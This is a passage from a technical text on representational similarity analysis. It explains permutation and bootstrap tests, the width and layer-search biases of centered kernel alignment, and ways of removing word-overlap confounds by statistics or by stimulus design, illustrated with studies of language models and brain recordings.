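A permutation test needs enough stimuli to allow many orderings of their labels. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven stimuli, since six allow only 720 orderings, and their toolbox requires 20 stimuli. The test also assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable when the two systems are unrelated. If the sentences come from several stories, for example, the shuffling should preserve that grouping.

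### Generalising to new people and new stimuli

Shuffling labels tests whether two RDMs are related at all. It can't show which of two models fits a brain region better, because it simulates the case where neither model is related to the region. Comparing the models requires an estimate of how much the difference in their fit would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

With enough subjects, a researcher can compute the difference for each person and run a t-test across people. This supports conclusions about new people who see the same stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers also generalise to new stimuli. They used two models that fitted the data equally well over a pool of 1,000 stimuli, and drew a small sample from the pool for each simulated experiment. Tests that accounted only for variation between subjects should have declared one model better 5%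 of the time. Their error rate grew with the number of subjects and reached 60% with 40. This happened because one model always fits a small sample slightly better by chance, and adding subjects only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

A bootstrap can estimate how much the score depends on the choice of stimuli. The researcher draws stimuli from the original set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score without the cells that compare a stimulus with itself. The spread of the scores over many such draws gives the estimate.

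Generalising to new people and new stimuli together is harder. Let P be the variance due to the choice of people, S the variance due to the choice of stimuli, and E the variance from measurement noise and from interactions between people and stimuli. The true variance is about P + S + E. Resampling people alone gives about P + E, because the noise comes along with the people, and resampling stimuli alone gives S + E. Resampling both at once gives P + S + 3E, which counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues' correction adds the first two estimates, doubles the sum and subtracts the third:

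2(P + E + S + E) − (P + S + 3E) = P + S + E.

With P = 1, S = 2 and E = 3, the true variance is 6, the uncorrected bootstrap gives 12, and the correction gives 2 × (4 + 5) − 12 = 6. (The exact version adjusts for sample size.)

One test of the method used fMRI data simulated from AlexNet, an image-recognition network. One layer served as the true model, and the analysis had to identify it. A wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3% of the simulations. The corrected bootstrap estimated the variance accurately with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli, and tests on mouse recordings gave consistent results. With fewer stimuli, the variance estimate was too high, which makes tests too conservative. Resampling few subjects made the estimate too low, which produces false positives.

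When researchers fit model parameters, such as weights for a network's features, to brain data, they need to crossvalidate over both people and stimuli, so that the test set contains none of those used for fitting. Fitting can be necessary. In the AlexNet simulations, some analyses that made fixed, incorrect assumptions about how voxels average neural activity consistently picked the wrong layer.

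When both systems are language models, there are no subjects to resample, so stimuli are the main thing left to resample. The 210 cells in each of Jeong's tables come from only 21 emotions, about half the number of stimuli at which the bootstrap became accurate in these simulations.

Even a properly tested correlation above zero is weak evidence for a particular model. Schütt and colleagues note that RDM correlations tend to be positive even between very different representations, because physically similar stimuli tend to be similar in each representation. They recommend comparing models with each other and with the noise ceiling instead of with zero.

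### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers who compare neural networks with each other often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2019. Let X be a table with one row for each of n stimuli and one column for each unit of the first network. Subtract each column's mean, then compute the inner product of every pair of rows, including each row with itself. This gives an n × n table K. The second network gives a table L in the same way. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two:

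CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²).

It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one rotates a representation or multiplies all its values by the same number.

The matrix K used in linear CKA and the RDM of squared Euclidean distances can each be computed from the other. The squared distance between stimuli i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Subtracting the row and column means from the RDM, adding back the overall mean and multiplying by −½ gives K. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between two RDMs after this centring. It also equals the whitened cosine of those RDMs when V describes independent and equally large noise, so the 0.89 in the table above is also the CKA score for that example. Shuffled labels give an average of 0.65.

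This high floor comes from the diagonals of K and L, which hold the inner product of each stimulus with itself. These values are never negative, and shuffling the stimuli only rearranges them along the diagonal, so they still add to the score. RSA normally leaves the diagonal out.

### Why CKA rises with width

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated how this floor depends on the width of the networks, meaning the number of units in a layer. Suppose that two representations are independent and have dₓ and d_y units, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and uncorrelated with the others in its network. The covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is truly zero. Estimated from n stimuli, it still averages zero, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are dₓ × d_y such covariances, so the expected sum of their squares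 is

dₓd_y / (n − 1).

This sum is the numerator of CKA, apart from a factor that cancels. If both networks have d units, dividing by the expected size of the denominator gives a chance score of about d/(n + d). With n = 1,000 stimuli, that is 0.43 for networks with 768 units and 0.80 for networks with 4,096. The chance score is usually lower for real hidden states because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

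The bias remains when the representations are related. Gröger and colleagues show, for instance, that if the true CKA is 0.25, the estimate approaches 1 as width grows and the number of stimuli stays fixed. They also compared real vision networks of different widths on the same 1,024 images and found that the score needed to exceed chance rose with the networks' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

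Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) address the problem in *Correcting biased centered kernel alignment measures in biological and artificial neural networks* with a debiased version of CKA. It removes the contribution of the diagonals and adjusts the centring accordingly, so the score for unrelated representations averages about zero and can be slightly negative. Gröger and colleagues found that their own correction, described below, closely matched debiased CKA.

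Correlation-based RSA doesn't have this floor. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with independent data, its scores stayed near zero regardless of width, and one of their appendices describes RSA as the exception. But the main text groups RSA with measures such as Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, and states that they inherit the width effect. Another appendix mentions "mild inflation" for RSA, below 0.1. The mean can't be inflated, because the average over all labellings is exactly zero for Pearson, Spearman and tau-a at any width. Scores from individual shuffles still vary around zero, so a positive score can arise by chance. The width effect thus applies to CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with a plain cosine on ordinary distances.

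### Searching over layers

Reporting the best layer inflates scores for all of these measures, including RSA. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, and researchers often report the highest score among them. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than their average, and it grows with the number of pairs. If shuffled RSA scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of 100 independent ones would be about 0.125. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper networks still gain an advantage. (Jeong avoided this problem by choosing each model's layer without reference to its agreement with other models.)

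Gröger and colleagues' calibration handles both width and depth. For a single pair of layers, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score s with the stimuli correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the stimuli in one network and recompute the score, at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s, and take the one 95% of the way up as the threshold t.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if that is negative.

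With a threshold of 0.5, calibration turns a CKA of 0.6 into 0.2 and leaves a perfect score at 1. When the reported result is a maximum over layers, each shuffle must apply to all layers of the network at once. One then recomputes the score for every pair of layers, keeps the highest from each shuffle, and takes the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair first and then choosing the best inflates the result again.

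### Do larger models converge?

The main application was to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model processes images and the other text. Part of their evidence was that similarity between vision and language models rises with the language models' performance.

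Gröger and colleagues repeated this analysis with 1,024 pairs of images and captions. They compared language models from three families with vision models from five, 204 combinations in all, and used the best pair of layers for each. They correlated the similarity scores, before and after calibration, with the language models' capability ranking. They used fewer models for Procrustes distance.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
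|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure is the fraction of each stimulus's ten nearest neighbours that the two models share. For unrelated models, the expected value is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever their width. This measure's relation to capability remained almost unchanged, while the trends in the other measures weakened or disappeared. The pattern was similar for video encoders. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of distances.

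The unbiased CKA row suggests that correcting for width isn't enough. Unbiased CKA removes the width bias, but it still had a clear trend until the calibration also accounted for the search over layers.

The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still above zero. Vision and language models also resembled each other globally, since all 204 combinations scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. The dispute is only about whether this resemblance grows with capability. The comparison of trends also left out RSA, which had shown no width effect.

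Gröger and colleagues also claim that models agree on which stimuli are neighbours but not on how close they are. They base this on a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close stimuli, which showed no agreement beyond chance for most combinations. Its raw scores were near 1 for all models. The range of distances it counts may be so narrow that nearly all pairs of different stimuli have no similarity, which would leave little information for detecting agreement.

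### Noise and sample size in training

Scores differ between pairs of networks partly for reasons other than chance. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate samples from the same source and measured how similar their representations became. "Sample size" in the title means the number of training examples, whereas n in the CKA formulas is the number of stimuli compared.

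For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derived the answer mathematically, assuming that the inputs in the two samples vary along the same directions. The training targets are a fixed linear function of the input plus noise. Let q be the signal-to-noise ratio, and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation ρ between what the two networks learn is

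- q / (q + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1
- αq / (q + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1

With q = 5, ρ is 0.36 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1, then rises to 0.33 at α = 1.1 and 0.83 at α = 2. At α = 1, the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, so noise has an extreme effect on its weights. Umar and Laio measured alignment by how well closeness in one network predicts closeness in the other, not with RSA. In this simple network, though, the squared distances would correlate at ρ², so the RSA score would also fall to 0 at α = 1 and then rise, reaching 0.11 at α = 1.1 and 0.69 at α = 2.

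Nonlinear networks showed a similar dip without falling to zero, as did image classifiers trained on separate subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Replacing some of the training labels with random ones made the classifiers less alike. The linear networks with α well above 1 were more alike when trained on cleaner data, but their test error was about the same at all noise levels. A low score between two networks can therefore come from noise in their training data, even if they share an architecture and perform equally well.

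## Removing the effect of shared words by statistics

Two systems can agree far beyond chance merely because some stimuli share words. A permutation test can't detect this lexical confound, because shuffling the stimuli breaks the match in wording along with every other match between the systems. The calibration by Gröger and colleagues can't detect it either, and they treat similarity inherited from the inputs as a separate problem from width and depth.

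The statistical remedy is to measure how similar the stimuli are in wording and subtract the agreement that this similarity explains. The result depends heavily on the measure chosen.

### How shared words make matrices agree

A model can give every word a random vector and represent a sentence by the average of its word vectors. If the vectors have many dimensions and the same length, any two are nearly at right angles. Two sentences that each have ten different words then have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 if they share six words and about 0.3 if they share three. A second model with different random vectors gives almost the same values, so the two RDMs correlate at nearly 1, although neither model encodes anything about meaning or grammar.

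Each layer of a typical language model adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so information about the original word tends to persist in hidden states, along with much else. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed how this can mislead in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, using the models of the time. An "eager beaver" is a hardworking person, so a model that represents the idiom should place it closer to "hardworking person" than to "impatient rodent", which replaces each word with a near-synonym but loses the meaning. They built 32,200 English and Portuguese sentences around such compounds and found that similarities were high overall but followed the individual words more than the idiomatic meaning.

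### Lexical baseline RDMs

Researchers compute a lexical baseline RDM from word overlap or static word embeddings alone. They often add nuisance RDMs for simple properties such as length.

| Baseline | Difference between two sentences | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 1 minus the share of their distinct tokens that both contain | Exact repetition | Synonyms, word order |
| TF-IDF | Cosine distance between word counts, with less weight on words that occur in many sentences | Repetition of distinctive words | Synonyms, word order |
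| Character n-grams | Mismatch in short letter sequences | Related forms such as "chase" and "chased" | Synonyms, most word order |
| Averaged static embeddings | Cosine distance between the averages of the words' fixed vectors | Shared words and similar word meanings | Word order, meaning in context |
| The model's embedding layer | The same, using the model's own stored token vectors | What the model had before its first layer | What the layers add |
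| Length and frequency | Absolute difference in word count or average log frequency | Effects of long sentences and rare words | Which words occur |

Token overlap counts "the" as much as "dog". TF-IDF corrects for this by giving common words less weight. The embedding layer uses the same tokens as the model, but it inherits any problems with the model's vectors, such as dominant dimensions.

### Partial correlation

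Call the model's RDM M, the target T (human ratings, for example) and the lexical baseline L. The partial correlation between M and T, controlling for L, is

(r_MT − r_ML × r_TL) / √((1 − r_ML²)(1 − r_TL²)).

The product r_ML × r_TL is the correlation M and T would have if their only linear connection were through L. The denominator rescales the numerator to the variation in M and T that L doesn't explain. One gets the same number by predicting the cells of M from L with a linear regression, doing the same for T, and correlating the two sets of prediction errors.

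Suppose that the model and target RDMs correlate at 0.50, and that they correlate with the lexical RDM at 0.60 and 0.70. The numerator is 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08, and the denominator is √(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.57. The partial correlation is therefore 0.14, so most of the agreement between model and target was associated with wording.

For the four sentences from the first section, the correlation between the model and the human ratings depends heavily on the choice of baseline. It is 0.79 with no control, 0.97 after controlling for word overlap, and −0.36 after controlling for the averaged static embeddings.

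The correlation rises to 0.97 because the control removes the best evidence against the model, which wrongly treated sentences A and B as almost identical. These sentences have the same words in a different order, so the overlap column is 0 for their pair and 1 for every other pair. A regression on this column fits AB exactly, so the partial correlation equals the ordinary correlation over the other five pairs. The −0.36 is no more trustworthy, because the static averages correlate with the model at 0.96, and controlling for them leaves less than 8% of the variance in the model's distances.

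Subtracting a multiple of the lexical RDM also assumes that lexical and other differences are additive. This is true of squared Euclidean distances if the two kinds of information occupy separate dimensions, because the total distance is a sum over dimensions. It is only approximately true of cosine distances and ranks.

### When the baseline is imperfect

A partial correlation removes only what the baseline captures. Suppose the lexical RDM in the earlier example measures word similarity with a reliability of 0.70, meaning that two independent measurements would correlate at 0.70. Random error then multiplies its correlations with other RDMs by √0.70, or 0.84. The correlations of 0.60 and 0.70 fall to 0.50 and 0.59, and the partial correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.29, even though the model and the target haven't changed. If the true correlation between the model and the target were 0.42,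 so that word similarity explained all of it, the partial correlation should be 0 but would come out at 0.18.

The problem affects any analysis that controls for a variable. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation, the correlation was still significant after controlling for the ratings.

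More data makes this worse, because a larger sample is more likely to detect the leftover confounding. Adding stimuli to an RSA study therefore can't make up for a poor lexical baseline. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's settings, with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 76% of the time. Error rates usually peaked at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because a very unreliable measure of the predictor makes any effect hard to detect and a very reliable control removes the confound.

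Their remedy is a structural equation model, which represents the true variable separately from its noisy measurement. With a single noisy control, the calculation only requires dividing each correlation with the control by the square root of the control's reliability, then applying the partial correlation formula. In the example, this restores the correlations of 0.60 and 0.70, and therefore the partial correlation of 0.14.

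Correcting the partial correlation for error in the baseline requires the baseline's reliability, which is hard to estimate. A token-overlap RDM is identical every time it is computed, so it looks perfectly reliable even though it makes systematic errors, such as treating "dog" and "hound" as unrelated. It is still possible to calculate how low the reliability would have to be for the corrected partial correlation to reach zero. Suppose the observed correlation between model and target is 0.50, and their correlations with the baseline are 0.50 and 0.59 respectively. The uncorrected partial correlation is then 0.29, and the corrected one reaches zero at a reliability of 0.59. If token overlap is less reliable than that, the 0.29 is not evidence that the model and target share anything beyond words.

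### Multiple regression and variance partitioning

To control for several baselines at once, researchers regress the cells of the target RDM on the cells of the others:

target distance = b₀ + b₁ × model distance + b₂ × lexical distance + b₃ × length difference + error.

In the example with a perfectly measured baseline, a regression on only the model and lexical RDMs gives standardised weights of 0.125 for the model and 0.625 for wording. Significance tests still have to shuffle or resample whole stimuli. The individual weights of similar baselines, such as token overlap and TF-IDF, can be unstable, but this matters less if the aim is only to remove the baselines' joint effect.

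Variance partitioning uses the same regressions to divide up the explained variance. In the example, the model alone explains 0.50² = 25% of the variance in the target, the lexical RDM alone explains 49%, and the two together explain 50%. The model's unique contribution is therefore 50 − 49 = 1%, the lexical RDM's is 50 − 25 = 25%, and the two share the remaining 24%. With the less reliable baseline, the model's unique contribution rises to about 6%.

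Regression cannot determine whether the shared 24% arises because the model and the target both reflect wording or because both reflect meaning, which is correlated with wording in these sentences. The shared part can also be negative. In the four-sentence example with word overlap as the baseline, it is −25%, because the model and the baseline together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. Removing lexical variance also changes the best score any model could reach, so the noise ceiling needs recomputing.

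### Regressing out input similarity

For image networks, the corresponding confound is visual similarity, which matters most in early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two scrambled copies of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, by adding different random noise to every weight. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two copies had a CKA of 0.99. The intact network and a version trained further on such photographs scored only 0.95, although they should have been more similar than the scrambled copies.

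The correction starts from a matrix K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs. It subtracts αK⁰ from each network's matrix K, choosing the number α that minimizes the sum of the squared cells of K − αK⁰, and then compares the remainders. After this correction, the trained pair scored higher than the scrambled copies, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43).

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared one ResNet with 50 others trained on different photographs, and counted how many pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, at most 28% of the trained pairs met this criterion with ordinary CKA, and all of them did with corrected CKA. The correction clearly helped RSA only in the first two blocks, and in the last two blocks no pair met the criterion on any measure. The correction also helped only slightly in a test of whether networks with similar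 representations have similar accuracy on distorted photographs, where it raised the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

On text, they trained copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected training to change the model more when the language was less like English. The language's similarity to English had a rank correlation of −0.36 with CKA between the original and retrained models, and 0.92 with corrected CKA. The improvement is large, but it rests on four languages, and it isn't obvious why training on Russian should change a multilingual model more than training on English.

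As the paper states it, the RSA version is flawed because its regression has no constant term. Omitting the constant is harmless for centred inner products, which average zero, but not for distances, which average more than zero. Suppose three pairs of inputs have distances 1, 2 and 3, and two networks both place every pair at distance 2. Then α is 12/14, and the remainders are 1.14, 0.29 and −0.57 in both networks. The remainders match perfectly, although neither network's distances vary with the input distances. An ordinary partial correlation avoids this problem because it includes the constant.

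Cui and colleagues assume that input similarity adds linearly to whatever else a layer encodes, and they acknowledge that this may fail in deep layers. Regressing out the previous layer's similarities instead of the input's helped in deep layers, but it also removes what the network had already computed by the previous layer. For a language model, the closest equivalent of K⁰ is the RDM of the embedding layer.

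### Prediction for held-out words

A lexical baseline can also be used to test whether other predictors do better. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested how much of a model's internal arrangement of words one can recover from its answers alone. They used eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 common English nouns. In a forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 such trials, so that it appeared with every other noun once. In a free-association task, the model wrote five words in response to each noun, and repeated this 126 times. The two tasks together took more than 17.5 million trials.

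Schiekiera and colleagues counted nouns with similar response patterns as similar, which gave one similarity matrix per task. They correlated each matrix with the cosine similarities between the model's hidden states, after subtracting the average vector. They left out the embedding layer because it mostly reflects the word's identity. For comparison, they used BERT, FastText static embeddings, and the average similarities from the hidden states of the other seven models.

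| Compared with the model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The 0.43 could largely reflect similarities that any text model captures, such as that between dogs and cats. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicted hidden-state similarity from FastText, BERT and the seven-model average, then added the behavioural similarities as predictors. They fitted it on pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and tested it on the 499,500 pairs among the remaining 1,000, so no noun appeared in both sets. The three baselines alone explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2.

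Forced choice thus contributed little that the baselines lacked. But the seven-model average isn't a purely lexical baseline, because it also contains any knowledge of meaning the models share. The 2.2 points measure what is particular to one model, not how much of the 0.43 reflects more than shared words. BERT's 0.11 also looks low for a model of word meaning, and a weak baseline leaves more for other predictors to explain. Its vectors came from the final layer, with every noun in the same short prompt, and a few dimensions can dominate cosines in BERT's late layers.

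The model-specific part seems to be small but real. Using only forced-choice similarities, a classifier identified which of the eight models had produced them with 99.96% accuracy on new words, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With free association, its accuracy was 58.7%. However, the gain from forced choice depended on preprocessing, and was only 0.4 points when the average vector was not subtracted from the hidden states.

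One study controlled for word frequency by splitting the nouns into three groups by frequency and comparing only nouns within the same group. Similarities from the forced-choice task still correlated with those from hidden states, at 0.37 for the rarest third and 0.47 for the most frequent, so large differences in frequency can't explain the agreement. Comparing within groups doesn't assume that frequency has a linear effect, as a linear regression does, but it uses fewer pairs of nouns.

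### Rewording questionnaire items

Questionnaire items on the same topic tend to share words, so removing the effect of shared words may also remove the effect of topic. Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, compared several controls on a 38-item survey about industrial parks. The survey's designers had assigned the items to nine topics. The researchers turned each item into a vector with the embedding model Qwen3 Embedding 4B and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of items. They measured how well the similarities reflected the topics with a contrast, which is the average similarity of pairs within a topic minus the average for pairs from different topics, divided by the standard deviation of all the similarities. The contrast for the original text was 1.056.

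| Version of the similarities | Contrast, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Predicted from surface features alone | 82.9% |
| After regressing out surface features | 63.3% |
| Without words found in at least half the items | 85.1% |
| Averaged over 30 paraphrases of each item | 83.7% |

The surface features were token overlap, character n-grams, TF-IDF, shared opening words and length. The first two rows add up to 146% because each contrast is divided by the standard deviation of its own similarities, so they aren't shares of a whole. Suppose that surface features explained half the variance and half the gap between the two averages. The explained and unexplained parts would each have 0.71 times the original standard deviation, so each would keep 0.5/0.71, or 71%, of the contrast. The figures show that wording alone can reproduce much of the topic structure and that some structure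 remains without it, but they don't measure how much is due to each.

A language model wrote the paraphrases under instructions to keep the meaning and avoid the survey's stock phrases. After paraphrasing, the contrast for individual topics ranged from 24% to 135% of its original value. In two public surveys, one of US federal employees and one of vocational interests, paraphrasing raised the overall contrast to 107% and 127% of the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that values above 100% arise because paraphrasing removes superficial overlap between different topics. Averaging 30 versions may also contribute, because it evens out chance differences in phrasing and so reduces the spread of the similarities.

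Paraphrases also keep some of the original words. An item about waste will probably use the word "waste" in most of its 30 versions. So the result is good evidence that the topic structure doesn't depend on particular phrases, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on particular words.

### When word meaning is the signal

Whether word meaning is a confound depends on the research question. If researchers are testing whether a model represents who chased whom, the similarity of "dog" and "hound" is a nuisance, and averaged static embeddings are a sensible control. But that similarity is much of what they want to measure when they are testing whether a model arranges concepts as people do. Controlling for static embeddings would then penalise a model for representing word meanings correctly. Token overlap is a safer control in that case because it removes the effect of repeated words but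 not of synonyms. Reporting the score under both controls shows how much of the agreement depends on the choice of control.

Researchers can also remove one property at a time to find out which ones account for the agreement. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, did this for concreteness, which is how far a word refers to something one can see or touch. Forty German speakers saw triplets drawn from 40 nouns and picked the odd one out, together covering all 9,880 possible triplets. Two nouns counted as more similar the more often people picked the third word in triplets containing both. Correlations between the resulting RDM and RDMs from five sets of German word vectors ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec. All five sets were static, since the researchers used only the stored token vectors from BERT and GPT-2.

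The human RDM also correlated at 0.53 with an RDM of differences in rated concreteness, after controlling for word frequency, length and spelling. To test whether concreteness contributed to the human RDM's agreement with models, Iaia and colleagues trained a regression to predict word vectors from concreteness, subtracted the predictions from the vectors of the 40 nouns, and computed new RDMs. The correlation between the human and model RDMs fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec. Removing frequency, length or spelling in the same way never lowered it by more than 7.6%.

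They conclude that concreteness substantially drives the alignment. Concreteness mattered more than the other properties they tested, but about four fifths of the correlation remained after they removed its effect. The choice of nouns also favoured concreteness, because they took all the nouns from the cluster of related words in which concreteness varied most and kept word length within a narrow range, which reduced the effect length could have. The concreteness ratings were automatic estimates derived from word vectors, so removing them may also have removed other information that word vectors encode.

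Even with better ratings, concreteness would be hard to isolate. Across the 40 nouns, it correlated at 0.93 with imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Removing imageability lowered the agreement less than removing concreteness did, but with a correlation this high, a small difference in how well each property is measured could determine which appears to matter more. Separating them would require nouns that differ in one property but not the other, just as separating words from structure requires sentences that vary one while holding the other fixed.

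## Removing the effect of shared words by design

Researchers can write stimuli in which word overlap is uncorrelated with the property of interest, instead of subtracting the effect of wording afterwards. With such stimuli, a model that registers only which words occur cannot get a high score.

Controlling for shared words matters because word content accounts for a large part of many embeddings. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compared several ways of predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words. Adding the word vectors, such as those for "red" and "ball", came close to the best method, a trained regression, although BERT fitted this pattern poorly. To the extent that sentence vectors behave like such sums, they ignore word order.

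### Swaps, paraphrases and shared tokens

Sentences A ("The dog chased the cat") and B ("The cat chased the dog") from the first section use the same words but differ in meaning because the roles are swapped. A and C ("A hound pursued a kitten") have similar meanings but share no content words. Paraphrases alone aren't a sufficient control, because averaged static embeddings also place C near A. To address this, we can replace the sentence about the bank with E ("A kitten pursued a hound"), which paraphrases B.

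| Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in who did what |
|---|---|---|
| AB, CE | 0 | 1 |
| AC, BE | 1 | 0 |
| AE, BC | 1 | 1 |

The two columns correlate at −0.5, so a model sensitive only to words would score −0.5 against meaning. Averaged static embeddings would get the same score, since they put AB and CE at distance 0 and the other four pairs at equal distances. The choice between these two baselines therefore doesn't matter with this design, whereas in the previous section they gave partial correlations of 0.97 and −0.36 for the same model.

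The score is negative because no two sentences in the set share both their words and their meaning. Adding a passive version of each sentence, such as "The cat was chased by the dog", supplies such pairs and brings the correlation to −0.17. A negative score can therefore come from the choice of stimuli, even if no system represents meaning in reverse.

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in only one respect, such as the order of the nouns. Comparing the two isolates the effect of that difference, but an RDM also has cells that compare sentences from different pairs, whose words differ. Researchers can leave those cells out or balance them, as in the table. Swapping nouns can also introduce other differences. "The ball kicked the boy" has the same words as "The boy kicked the ball" but is much less plausible, and a model might represent the two sentences differently for that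 reason alone.

Another technique is to read the hidden state at a token that is the same in every sentence. At "chased", A and B start from the same stored vector, so any difference in later layers must come from the surrounding words. This removes the effect of the token's own identity but not the effect of its neighbours. A model could copy "dog" into the hidden state for "chased" without recording whether the dog did the chasing, so the technique works best combined with swaps.

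### Verbs and pronouns in BERT

Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used this combination to test whether BERT's hidden state for a verb reflects the verb's subject more than another noun in the sentence. They generated about 1,860 sentences like "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and the same number with a relative clause in place of the prepositional phrase. Any noun could fill either slot, so "The cars by the doctors are ugly" also occurred. The two nouns were both singular or both plural, so the choice of "is" or "are" did not indicate which one was the subject.

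They took the hidden state of "is" or "are" from BERT's last layer and compared its RDM with three artificial ones. For each artificial RDM, they joined the verb's static embedding to that of one noun: the subject, the other noun, or a random noun absent from the sentence. All three include the verb to account for the difference between "is" and "are". The scores are Spearman correlations over 100 random samples of 200 sentences.

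A second experiment did the same for pronouns. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", the pronoun refers to the politician, but replacing "himself" with "him" makes it refer to the person.

| Hidden state taken at | Subject or antecedent | Other noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, after a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| Verb, after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
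| Pronouns like "himself" | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Pronouns like "him" | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

Half of each artificial vector represents the verb or pronoun itself, so even the random noun scored high, and only the differences within a row are informative. Both nouns in the sentence scored higher than the random one, and the grammatically linked noun always scored highest. Closeness can't explain the result for verbs, since the subject is further from the verb than the other noun. For pronouns, the antecedent is the second noun in one sentence type and the first in the other, so a preference for one position can't explain both results.

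The differences between the two nouns are small, from 0.011 to 0.046. Lepori and McCoy report p < 0.001 for all of them, but their test treated the 100 samples as independent although all came from the same corpus. Drawing more samples would have lowered the p-value without adding any sentences. The test shows that the differences are stable within this corpus, but they may not hold for other nouns and verbs.

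Lepori and McCoy also trained a classifier to predict, from the verb's hidden state and the static embedding of another word in the sentence, whether that word was the subject. It did no better than always choosing the more common answer. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each input and cannot check whether the two match. If it scored "doctors" above "cars" as the subject of one sentence, it had to do the same in the swapped sentence, so its failure is not evidence against BERT.

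In a third experiment, Lepori and McCoy used the special token that BERT adds to the start of every text, whose hidden state often serves as a vector for the whole sentence. Its RDM matched the main verbs best, at 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 for subjects. Direct objects also scored higher than subjects, which they could not explain. This experiment had no swaps, and each slot had its own list of ten words, so the words in one list may have differed more from each other than those in another. The example subjects are all people (a painter, a politician, a lawyer), while the objects include a lamp and a chair.

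### A brain study with six blocks of sentences

*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) applied a controlled design to brain recordings. The study appeared in eLife, which publishes reviews alongside its papers, and the researchers revised it in May 2026.

They wrote 108 sentences in six blocks of 18. Each block varied a base sentence, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some versions added modifiers like a time or place, which changes the words but little of the meaning. Others replaced the subject, verb or object. The crucial versions swapped roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs, of which 918 lie within a block and share many words.

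Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most. Most saw each sentence four times. The main analysis used only voxels in the brain's language network that responded consistently across repetitions. Fodor and colleagues computed an RDM for each reader, correlated it with each model's RDM while controlling for differences in sentence length, and averaged the correlations over readers.

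They focused on four kinds of model:

- The averaged-word model uses averaged static embeddings, leaving out function words.
- The transformer score is the average of the separate scores of five models that turn a sentence into one vector: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI embedding model.
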